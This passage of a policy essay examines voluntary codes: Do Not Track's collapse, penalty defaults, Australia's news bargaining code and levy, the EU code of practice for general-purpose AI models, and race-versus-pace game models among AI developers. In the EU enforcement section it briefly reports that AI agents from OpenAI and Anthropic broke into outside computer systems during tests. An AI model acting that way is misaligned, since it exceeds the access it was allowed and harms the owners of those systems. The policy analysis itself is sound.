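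By early 2026 about a dozen states required companies to honour such signals. These laws define selling data and targeted advertising, so nobody has to agree on what "tracking" means. Colorado's rules bar a browser that comes with a device from turning the signal on by default, but they treat installing a browser marketed for privacy as a choice that companies must respect. In October 2025 California went further and required every browser to offer the setting from January 2027.

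The new signal gives advocates less than they wanted from Do Not Track. It mainly restricts what companies do with data after collecting it, and its legal force depends on where the user lives. But a company that ignores it can expect a penalty, which was never true of Do Not Track.

### Would better rules have helped?

Tene and Hughes blamed much of the failure on procedure. Members did not know whose agreement they needed. According to Mayer, the chairs said early on that a deal required support from browser makers, user representatives and the companies that tracked users, which gave each bloc a veto. Later the group made some decisions by online votes, which looked more like majority rule, so it mattered who had a seat. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part and large non-profits $7,900, while seven invited experts paid nothing. The DAA attended alongside its member associations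 and many of their member companies. Mayer thought the advertisers had packed the group mainly to make agreement harder. Some industry participants complained that the cost favoured a few multinationals over small firms.

Delay was also easy because anyone could reopen an old issue, and the list of issues grew to more than 240. Until 2013 the chairs mostly helped others talk, and nobody had the authority to turn the discussion into a compromise text. The mailing list made things worse, because some members felt they had to answer every message in case the others took their silence for agreement. This problem comes from the consensus rule itself, which depends on whether anyone objects.

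Tene and Hughes found that the parties could not even agree on technical facts. Wiley thought replacing an identifier with a scrambled code was enough to separate data from a person, while Mayer and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought someone could reverse the process. Mayer said W3C had no way to make the two sides produce their experts. W3C did invite a specialist on anonymising data in January 2013 and two accountants from Deloitte in March, but the disagreements continued.

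They proposed achievable goals, clear rules for decisions, fair representation, an early draft, a chair who can put decisions in writing, and a threat of regulation if the talks fail. Swire's time as co-chair was an imperfect trial of several of these remedies, because it came late and neither side fully accepted that the chairs had the right to decide. He proposed criteria in February, a single draft in June and a written decision in July, but by late September both Mayer and the DAA had left. Had W3C started with these methods in 2011, the group might have finished before Microsoft acted. Zaneis said that the industry's early position had been to treat a standard signal as an opt-out. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who helped edit the compliance document, recalled that both sides had made real concessions and expected the signal at least to stop targeting.

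Even that deal would probably have been fragile. Microsoft could have changed its default just as easily after the group finished, and the advertisers could then have stopped honouring the signal. W3C had already completed one privacy standard that few people used. Its Platform for Privacy Preferences, issued in 2002, let browsers read websites' privacy policies automatically. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of websites posted bogus policies to get around the browser's cookie blocking.

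The most likely explanation is that a narrow bargaining range existed in early 2012 and disappeared as more browsers sent the signal. Better procedure could have helped the parties reach agreement while that range existed, but after mid-2013 it could only have helped them recognize the deadlock sooner. Simcoe's finding that commercial stakes slow down standards committees explains some of the delay, but not why no text was acceptable to both wings.

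Of the proposed remedies, only the threat of regulation would have changed what the parties could expect if they walked out. The FTC's chair, Edith Ramirez, said she would not wait endlessly, but a Senate bill to regulate tracking sat in committee, as Pfeifle reported. Advertisers could let the talks drag on and lose almost nothing. The success of Global Privacy Control suggests that the lack of a credible threat of regulation mattered more than the chairs' lack of authority, since the states required companies to obey a signal without first getting the companies' agreement.

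### Leaving as a tactic

A party that walks out withholds the approval the others need to present the text as a joint achievement, but it also loses the chance to improve the text. Whether leaving is worthwhile depends on what the others still need from that party. The Do Not Track standard could work only if advertisers adopted it, so they could leave the negotiations and still block it.

The advertisers could walk out without giving up their influence. On the day the DAA left, three of its members, including the IAB, said they would stay in the group. AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group* quotes Zaneis, who supported the departure as a DAA board member but promised that the IAB would remain. He told a reporter that if only two stakeholders remained, those two would write the standard. The coalition could therefore call the process a failure while its members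 kept their seats. Those seats did not prevent the strict draft of 2015, but the draft posed little threat to companies that planned to ignore it.

Threatening to leave can be a way to bargain. In June 2013 Mayer proposed closing the group if it missed its July deadline. AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates Reach For Cyanide Pill On ‘Do Not Track’ Process* suggested that this might be an attempt to gain leverage, because many people expected failure to make a law more likely. If so, it didn't work, as the chairs let the deadline pass and Congress didn't enact a law. Mayer had another option that didn't require advertisers' consent, since he had written a proposal for Firefox to block outside companies' cookies by default. After resigning he turned to the Cookie Clearinghouse, a project by Mozilla and Stanford to list which cookies browsers should accept, according to AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer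 to Do Not Track Working Group I Quit* (2013).

Advocates without such an alternative usually have less power when they leave, as the facial recognition walkout showed.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, faced a similar choice at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that several large technology companies founded in 2016 to work with researchers and civil society. It resigned in October 2020, saying in its letter that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking and that it had not seen the partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which was an unlikely goal for a body whose founders included companies developing the technology.

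The partnership argued that companies and their critics could do useful work together without settling such questions. It gave non-profit organisations an equal share of board seats and produced research and recommended practices, not binding rules. Earlier in 2020 it had published a guide to how facial recognition systems work, which did not call for a ban. This was a reasonable result by the partnership's own standard, but it was of little use to an organisation that had joined to change what companies did.

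Access Now lost little by leaving, because there was no text on facial recognition for it to influence. It also had little power to hurt the partnership, which had about a hundred other members and did not need Access Now's consent. Organisations with narrower aims had more reason to stay. In 2023 the partnership published a voluntary framework for AI-generated media. The human rights group WITNESS had helped to develop it, and OpenAI and TikTok were among the first to support it.

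## When the law stands behind the code: Australia's news code and the EU code for AI models

Advertisers could walk away from Do Not Track because they expected nothing worse outside the talks. A legislature can change that by setting in advance an unpleasant consequence for failing to agree. Australia did this to get online platforms to pay news publishers. The European Union did something similar for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are used in chatbots. Both got further than NTIA or W3C, but neither got terms that all the parties accepted.

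### What a penalty default is for

The idea of a "penalty default" comes from contract law, where Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced it in 1990. Courts use default rules to fill gaps in contracts, usually by guessing what the parties would have agreed. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that a penalty default instead fills the gap in a way that at least one party dislikes, so that party has a reason to raise the subject before signing. A standard example is a contract for goods that doesn't state a quantity. American courts generally refuse to enforce it, which in effect sets the quantity at zero. The parties state a quantity because neither wants that result.

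Ayres and Gertner were mainly interested in getting people to reveal information, and a legal fallback could do this for codes too. Suppose the fallback for Do Not Track had been a law requiring outside companies to delete all their logs after one day. Advertisers who needed logs to detect fraud would have had to explain how long they needed them, and would have had a reason to give something up in return for a longer period. Without such a law, they could ask to keep logs for years and wait.

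Kaminski applied the idea to NTIA's privacy talks in 2016. With the implied steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. NTIA wanted companies to take part in writing rules and to contribute what they knew about their own technology.
2. Companies could keep that knowledge to themselves or stay away, so they needed a reason to cooperate. An unattractive fallback would have given them one.
3. The United States had little federal privacy law and little enforcement. The shortage was worst for new technologies, which were the ones NTIA chose: apps, facial recognition and drones.
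4. A company therefore expected to carry on much as before if the talks failed, and had little reason to concede anything.
5. Companies might even see the talks themselves as the penalty, since a code could leave them worse off than no code.

In 2012, Rubinstein and Hirsch had already given the reason for the last step, which is that adopting a code exposes a company to FTC charges it would not otherwise face.

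The texts that came out of the talks fit Kaminski's argument. The app code and the facial recognition document were both weak, and so, according to the ACLU, was the 2016 drone document. Stanley (2016), in *Industry-Dominated Group Writes Drone Privacy "Best Practices" That Don't Deserve the Name*, complained that its exceptions and vague wording would let companies violate people's expectations while claiming to comply. But three weak texts from one convenor can't show that the missing penalty was the cause, because NTIA also had no power to decide anything. And the DNA companies adopted real screening rules with no law behind them, when the rules cost little and large customers wanted them. Kaminski's argument is most convincing for expensive terms that customers don't demand.

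Besides Congress, the FTC could have supplied a fallback, and Rubinstein and Hirsch wanted it to. They suggested that the agency treat companies' existing codes as enforceable promises, but give favourable treatment only to companies that adopted a code negotiated with consumer groups. It could also enforce an agreement on data transfers from Europe that several thousand American companies had joined. Those companies would then face FTC charges with or without a code, so they would have less to lose by adopting one.

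Their boldest proposal was for the FTC to use its power over unfair practices to enforce the White House's seven privacy principles before Congress had passed them. A company following a negotiated code would have been safe, while other companies would have had to guess what the FTC considered unfair. This would have been a real penalty default, but it was legally risky because only three of the seven principles had long been a basis for FTC cases. NTIA's talks went ahead without the proposal.

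### How strict a code can a threat produce?

Environmental economists have studied a similar arrangement, in which a polluting industry agrees to clean up and the government drops a plan to regulate it. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator bargaining with one firm, or with an industry representative, over how far to cut pollution. If they fail to agree, the legislature passes a law with probability p.

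The firm can meet a target more cheaply under an agreement than under a law, because it can choose its own methods. Call the cost of a cut of size a C_V(a) under a voluntary agreement and C_L(a) under a law, and let B(a) be the benefit to the public. If the law would require a cut of L, the firm will accept any agreement for which

C_V(a) ≤ p × C_L(L),

and the regulator will accept any agreement for which

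B(a) − C_V(a) ≥ p × [B(L) − C_L(L)].

Since the agreement saves money, some cut satisfies both conditions whenever p is above zero. (In the earlier example of industry and advocates, weak threats left no terms both sides would accept because the advocates lost credibility by signing, which nobody in this model does.) The size of the cut depends on the strength of the threat and on which side bargains better, so Segerson and Miceli concluded that the environment could end up cleaner or dirtier than without agreements.

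An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each unit of pollution cut is worth 20 to the public, and that cutting *a* units costs *a*² under a law and 0.8*a*² under an agreement. The best law would then require a cut of 10 units.

| Chance of a law | Smallest cut the regulator accepts | Largest cut industry accepts | Average cut if they wait for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
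| 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 8 |

With an even chance of a law, a regulator with strong bargaining power could get a pollution cut of 7.9, compared with an average of 5 from waiting. A weak one might settle for 2.8, which can be a reasonable choice because it counts the money industry saves as well as the cleaner air. But an environmental group that cares only about pollution should refuse anything below 5. So even a credible threat can produce a code that protects people less than waiting for a law would on average. This is the main objection to using threats this way, and the code may prevent a law for years.

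The model leaves out several things that matter for technology codes. It has only one firm or one representative, so nobody can stay out and let others bear the cost, as the DNA suppliers who refuse to screen do. It also treats the chance of a law as fixed, whereas real companies lobby to reduce it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), the political process determines both the law's content and its chance of passing.

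Other economists doubted that a serious threat usually exists. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that governments may turn to weak agreements because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. In that case the agreement hasn't displaced a better law, so critics who accuse a code of blocking legislation need to show that the legislation had a chance of passing. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, showed that some agreements could raise industry's costs and leave society worse off.

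### Australia's news talks

In December 2019 the Australian government asked its competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), to help Google, Facebook and news publishers write voluntary codes. The platforms and publishers had until November 2020, and the government said it would consider a mandatory code if they failed. Publishers wanted payment for the news that appeared in search results and social media feeds. The platforms thought they already gave publishers something valuable by sending them readers.

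The talks ended before the deadline. In April 2020 the ACCC advised that the parties were unlikely to agree on payment, and ministers told it to draft a mandatory code instead. The pandemic had just cut publishers' advertising income, so delay hurt them much more than it hurt the platforms.

So a general warning about future regulation did not produce a code, and neither did the British government's hint about legislation on AI training. Google announced licensing deals with a few Australian publishers in June 2020, after ministers had ordered a mandatory code but before they published a draft. Most deals came from early 2021 onward, after the platforms had seen a draft law that set out the consequences of refusing. The voluntary and mandatory attempts involved the same companies and the same dispute, so comparing them is a better test than most, although the voluntary talks had only a few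 months.

Google and Facebook opposed the draft code. Google said in January 2021 that it might withdraw its search engine from Australia. The following month, Facebook stopped Australians from viewing or sharing news on its platform. It restored news within days, after the government agreed to amendments. Thubron's *Australia gives Google, Meta, and TikTok a choice* contrasts this block with the company's much longer one in Canada. Parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code on 25 February 2021.

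### How final-offer arbitration works

Under the 2021 code, the Treasurer can designate a platform, which must then bargain in good faith with any eligible news business that asks. If they can't agree on a price, they go to mediation and then to final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one figure, and a panel must choose one of the two unless it considers both clearly against the public interest. The panel takes into account what the news is worth to the platform, what the platform is worth to the publisher, what the news costs to produce, and whether the payment would place an undue burden on the platform.

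An arbitration panel that is free to name any figure may split the difference between the two sides, which rewards both for exaggerating. Requiring the panel to choose one of the two offers discourages this. If the panel privately thinks A$30 million a year is fair, the publisher asks for A$45 million and the platform offers nothing, the panel will choose the publisher's figure because it is closer to 30. The platform could have won by offering A$20 million, which is closer still.

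The two offers can stay far apart. Suppose both sides think the panel's figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 40, and that the panel will choose the closer offer. The platform's best strategy is then to offer 20 and the publisher's is to ask for 40, which gives each an even chance of winning. A private deal at 30 has the same average result without the risk and with lower legal fees, so both have a reason to settle before they reach the panel. A platform that could once refuse a deal and pay nothing now expects to pay about 30 if it refuses.

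Google and Facebook signed more than 30 deals. Rod Sims, then chair of the ACCC, estimated that they were worth more than A$200 million a year, but the contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The Treasurer never designated a platform, and no arbitration panel ever set a price. A February 2021 amendment required the Treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it, so each deal made arbitration less likely.

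The parties negotiated to avoid the penalty default, which is how one should work. But when private deals replace a law, a platform can leave some publishers out. Facebook refused to make deals with SBS, a public broadcaster, and The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. Neither could take Facebook to arbitration, because only the Treasurer could start that process.

### Why Meta could stop paying

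When Facebook's deals expired in 2024, its parent company, Meta, declined to renew them. *A Journalism Tax Is a New Front in Australia's War on American Tech* (O'Rourke, 2026), a critical article in the magazine *Reason*, reports that Meta argued only 3% of its content was related to news.

The Treasurer could have responded by designating Meta. But *Australia passes law pushing digital platforms to pay news publishers* (Hamit, 2026) describes the loophole that made this unattractive: a platform could avoid paying by removing news from its service. The penalty for refusing a deal could therefore never exceed what a platform would lose by removing news. If Meta was right about the 3%, it would lose little. Google had more to lose, since people use search engines to find news, and in 2026 it still cited its commercial agreements with Australian publishers.

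Meta had already used this option in Canada. After the Online News Act became law there in 2023, Google agreed to pay $100 million to Canadian news outlets in return for an exemption, while Meta blocked news and kept it blocked. CityNews' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) describes a Politico report that Meta later offered to restore news, pursue deals with publishers and fund two positions at a journalism organisation in exchange for an exemption. The proposal was part of wider trade negotiations with the United States, which collapsed in August 2026, and the Canadian minister would not discuss it. If the report is accurate, Meta was willing to restore news only if it was exempt from the law, and it could use a trade dispute between two governments as leverage.

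### A levy with a discount for deals

On 20 August 2026 the Australian parliament passed a replacement, the News Bargaining Incentive. Business Day's *Australia to tax tech giants for unpaid local news content* (2026) sets out its terms. A platform with a significant search or social media service and more than A$250 million in local advertising revenue owes 2.5% of that revenue. It can reduce this charge by making deals with at least eight publishers. Each dollar it pays a large publisher takes A$1.50 off the charge, and each dollar to a small or medium-sized one takes off A$2. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the charge.

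A platform with A$1 billion in local advertising revenue would owe a levy of A$25 million. It could cancel the whole levy by paying about A$16.7 million to large publishers or A$12.5 million to smaller ones. The levy applies whether or not a platform carries news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*), so Meta could no longer avoid paying by dropping news. This also makes the levy hard to describe as payment for news, and Meta has called it a "discriminatory tax".

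The levy makes refusing to deal more expensive, but it also limits how much publishers can expect to be paid. In the example, a platform that cares only about its bill will never pay large publishers more than A$16.7 million, however valuable their news is. ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News* cites calculations based on an earlier draft that put Meta's bill at more than A$33 million a year. Press reports had valued Meta's expired deals at about A$70 million a year. If both figures are roughly right, Meta could satisfy the new law for much less than it used to pay.

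ChannelNews also gives the government's estimates of the total. Fair deals would bring publishers between A$200 million and A$250 million a year. If the platforms refused to deal and paid the levy, the government would collect between A$350 million and A$400 million and pass it on to publishers, mostly according to how many journalists they employ. Publishers as a group would therefore do better if the talks failed. But no publisher can count on the others to hold out, and a platform may need deals with only eight of them, so each has a reason to sign before it is left with nothing.

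The levy did not need the parties' consent, but they still bargained over its terms. The spring draft had a lower rate, 2.25%, and smaller discounts for deals with small publishers. According to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), ministers lowered the cap on one outlet's share of a platform's levy from 25% to 17% in early August. They reversed the change after Nine and News Corp, two of the largest publishers, objected that the lower cap undervalued the companies with the most journalists. Google wanted the levy to cover OpenAI, Microsoft and Snapchat because people now get their news in new ways, but the levy still does not cover AI platforms. Deals count only if the parties complete them before the platform's financial reporting period ends, so the first real evidence of whether the levy works will come then.

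### Writing the EU code without a vote

The Australian government threatened companies with a law if they did not agree, whereas the EU passed its law first and then invited people to help work out how companies could comply. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every developer must document its models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft and cyberattacks.

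These duties are broad, so the Act called for a code of practice to fill in the details. If nobody had produced an adequate code by August 2025, the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, could have written binding rules itself. This was a mild penalty default, because the Act allowed but did not require the Commission to step in. The companies' legal duties would begin in any case.

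The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024. It gave the work to independent experts, who chaired four working groups, rather than asking the participants to reach a consensus. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) counts 13 experts and more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The participants sent in comments on three drafts and discussed them in meetings, but the experts decided what went into the text, and nobody else had a vote or a veto. The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which some civil society groups regarded as privileged access.

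Peter Swire had tried to exercise this kind of authority over Do Not Track, but the advertisers never fully accepted it and could make the standard useless by ignoring it. AI developers could also reject the text they were given, but the law behind it would still apply to them. The chairs still had to consider what developers would sign, because a code that none of them adopted would have embarrassed the Commission almost as much as having no code.

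### What changed, and who objected

The first draft, in November 2024, was an outline with many open questions. The second, in December, added detail, including indicators to measure whether companies had kept their commitments. The third, in March 2025, dropped most of those indicators and shortened the text. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that the final version was due in May but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect.

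In one especially contentious change, the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks that developers must always assess to a list of risks that they might consider. Civil society groups protested that this weakened the protection of fundamental rights. The final text requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion over these.

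The other change concerned datasets obtained from third parties. The second draft called for companies to check the copyright status of these datasets. The third called only for reasonable efforts to obtain information about them, and the final version left the measure out. Signatories still promise not to get around paywalls, to obey machine-readable instructions that bar their web crawlers, to take steps against output that infringes copyright, and to give rights holders a contact for complaints.

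Rights holders' organisations called the result a missed opportunity and complained that it served developers. They had wanted to know which works developers had used, but the code did not require companies to list them. Developers complained about the same chapter for the opposite reason. Google signed the code but warned that parts of it departed from EU copyright law and might expose trade secrets.

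A similar quarrel over copyright had ended the British talks, but the EU code still appeared because its chairs could publish it without resolving the dispute. They settled on a rule for web crawlers and left most of the dispute over payment to contracts and courts. This diluted the code in a useful way, because a promise to obey websites' instructions gives publishers something specific to enforce.

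### Who signed, and what they got

The day after the code was published, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. By 1 August, the day before the duties began, 26 companies had signed, including Google and OpenAI but not Meta. The legal deadline probably helped, since it left companies only three weeks to decide whether to sign a text they had argued over for most of a year.

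Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The code states that it helps companies meet existing obligations "without creating new ones", as quoted in the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Meta still had a point, because the Act requires a developer to have a copyright policy but doesn't mention a contact for complaints or specify how to handle them. The code includes instructions on both, which signatories have to follow, while a company that doesn't sign can try to show that something else is good enough.

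xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Because the code has separate chapters, the Commission could record xAI's agreement on safety without waiting for it to accept the rest. The Do Not Track group couldn't do this with its compliance document, in which every permitted use depended on the definition of tracking. But when companies can sign part of a code, a developer can take the commitments that suit it and still appear on the Commission's page.

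That page, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. The list had shrunk, but the large developers that signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were still on it, along with Anthropic and Mistral. Meta was not on it, and neither were the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

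A company that signs must still comply with the Act, but it can demonstrate compliance by following the code, which the Commission promises will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. For the first year, the Commission treated early signatories that did not yet meet every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. This gives them a regular place to discuss how to interpret the code, which the rights holders and civil society groups that commented on the drafts do not automatically have.

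A company that does not sign the code must prove in some other way that it complies with the law. The Commission has suggested that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and has warned that it may receive more requests for information. Not signing therefore brings extra work and some uncertainty. That was apparently enough to persuade most large Western developers to sign, which presumably expected to do much of what the safety chapter required anyway, but not a company that objected to the code's substance and could afford the lawyers.

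### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The threat of a fine may do little to deter a company that doubts the Commission can check its claims.

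The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside computer systems during tests that summer. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

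Some of the companies that received requests were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean a company has broken the law, but if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The convenors in the earlier cases had no similar power over companies that stayed away.

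The requests also give the code some force over companies that never signed it. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before EU regulators, reads the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as showing that the Office expects a company either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If that reading is right, officials now judge every company against the code, and Meta, which refused to sign, could still have to explain how its practices compare with it.

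The EU has also banned some AI systems instead of seeking a code for them. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. Legislators could prohibit these systems because they agreed that nobody should sell them. By contrast, they wanted companies to keep selling the most advanced models but make them safer, and they needed the companies' knowledge to work out how.

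### Did legal backing end the deadlock?

In the EU, legal backing ended the deadlock over whether a text would exist, because the chairs could finish it without everyone's consent and the companies had a reason to sign. The disagreement over copyright continued, as shown by complaints from both sides, xAI's partial signature and probably Meta's refusal to sign. It is still uncertain whether signatories would apply the text in the same way to the same case, since words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" are open to dispute. But an official can now decide such disputes, subject to the courts.

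Australia's law produced payments to publishers but no agreement on whether platforms owe them anything. Meta's position hardly changed between 2021 and 2026, but the cost of acting on it rose in 2021, fell when Meta found that it could do without news, and rose again with the levy. A government that relies on a penalty default has to keep checking whether companies have found a cheaper way to avoid it.

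The two cases support Kaminski's claim that a fallback matters, but they suggest that it needs to be specific. The vague warnings in Australia in 2019 and Britain in 2023 achieved very little, whereas a published formula and a set of duties with a start date changed what companies did. Neither case separates the effect of the law from that of a convenor with the power to decide, because the EU had both and Australia gave up on a negotiated code. The cases also don't show that the results were as strict as a law written without industry's help would have been. The final EU code was weaker in places than its second draft, and Segerson and Miceli's model gives no reason to expect otherwise when a regulator badly wants companies to sign.

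Both laws also depend on access to a market. Australia can tax advertising sold to Australians, and the EU can restrict models offered to Europeans. Both would find it much harder to regulate a developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only in its own laboratory abroad.

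## How bargaining among competing AI developers differs

Australia and the EU could change what companies expected to happen if they refused a deal. In the earlier cases, companies mostly faced people who wanted things the companies didn't, such as consent rules or payment. AI developers negotiating safety commitments also have to worry about what their rivals will do. They may all want more time to make powerful systems safe, but still refuse to slow down because each fears that another will use the time to get ahead.

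### What cost and consent become

For a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, the main drawbacks of a safety commitment are delay, less computing power for other work and lost market share. Chips that run safety tests can't train a new model or serve customers at the same time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three rival labs and assumes that a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning commercial leadership, compared with 33% if all three are level. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might worry much more about a year's delay than about the cost of employing safety staff.

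Consent also works differently for catastrophic AI risk. A photo service could ask its users for permission to recognise them, but an AI developer can't ask everyone whom a catastrophe might harm, and those people can't opt out. So the dispute is about who may accept the risk on the public's behalf. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, company officials decide whether to go ahead with a model. The policy also recommends that third parties eventually judge whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough.

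Outsiders can't judge those arguments without seeing the evidence, so developers also bargain over access. A company might offer anything from a redacted report to an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access. More access makes a developer's promises easier to believe but also raises the risk that its trade secrets will leak to the rivals it is negotiating with.

### A pledge between two developers

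Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or to pace, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The invented numbers below show how much one developer values each outcome. The other has the same preferences.

| This developer's choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with verification and penalties | 2.5 | 2 |

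Without verification, each developer does better by racing, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if its rival paces and 2 rather than 1 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by pacing. The bargaining range in this prisoner's dilemma isn't empty, because both would be better off with an agreement to pace, but neither can trust the other to keep it.

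If inspectors can detect a broken pledge and penalties cut the gain from racing alone to 2.5, a developer now does better by pacing when its rival paces, but still does better by racing when its rival races. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers restraint only if the others are restrained. If the rival paces with probability q, pacing yields 3q + 1(1 − q) on average and racing yields 2.5q + 2(1 − q), so pacing is better only if q is above two-thirds.

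A 90% reliable rival easily meets that condition. But suppose a developer has five such rivals, all independent of one another, and one defection would break the deal. The chance that all five keep their word is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the developer should race. Each rival would have to be about 92% reliable to make pacing worthwhile.

This calculation may understate the chance that a deal holds. If the same event, such as a breakthrough by a company outside the deal, would lead all five developers to defect, their decisions aren't independent. The chance that all five comply could then be close to 90%. A deal might also survive one defector, and even if the decisions are independent, the chance that at least four of the five comply is about 92%.

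*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that help developers cooperate, which correspond closely to the numbers in the example. "High trust" means a high q. "Shared upside" is the value of pacing together, and "shared downside" is the harm from racing together. "Low exposure" means losing little if a rival cheats, and "low advantage" means gaining little by cheating. In the game with penalties, a half-point improvement in any of the last four lowers the required q from 67% to 50%. With five rivals who are each 90% reliable, that would be enough to make pacing worthwhile.

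Askell and colleagues also thought that developers might misjudge these numbers, for example by focusing too much on relative gains or by believing that their interests conflict more than they do. Correcting such mistakes takes little effort, but it doesn't help when a developer really would gain 4 by racing alone, because that developer has understood the game correctly.

### Why rivals cut corners

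*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

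If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1, so that dropping all precautions could make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| Enmity | Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows every team's capability |
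|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |

In this model of competing AI teams, less enmity makes development much safer, while more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, making capabilities public also increases the danger. The leading team then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and cuts corners when a rival is close behind. This complicates a pacing agreement, because inspectors who check that a rival has slowed down may also reveal how close it is. The teams in the model can't make agreements, so the result doesn't show that verification would do more harm than good. But it suggests that inspectors should report whether a company has kept its promise and reveal as little as possible about how advanced its models are.

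### Does a shared catastrophe make companies stop?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which companies race to release a dangerous system even though a catastrophe would hurt the winner too. Suppose a company expects its rival to release such a system whatever the company itself does. If the catastrophe would be equally likely and equally bad whichever of them went first, waiting would lose the company the prize for being first without reducing the danger. The company therefore races however large the catastrophe would be.

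The danger starts to affect each company's decision if one company's restraint can lead the other to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide how fast to advance while a safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises steadily. A firm that goes beyond the threshold risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, tied firms can't sustain pacing forever. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable outcomes, as in the assurance game. According to Gan's summary, high risk rules out perpetual racing, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

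Pacing is also more likely when safety progress is faster and firms are more patient. But patience can delay agreement on the terms, as Fearon argued for states. AI developers might hold out over whose measure of capability to use or how long a pause should last.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that firms facing a high enough risk relative to their profits want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. But when they can't reliably observe whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition. This makes verification essential even between developers that want to stop.

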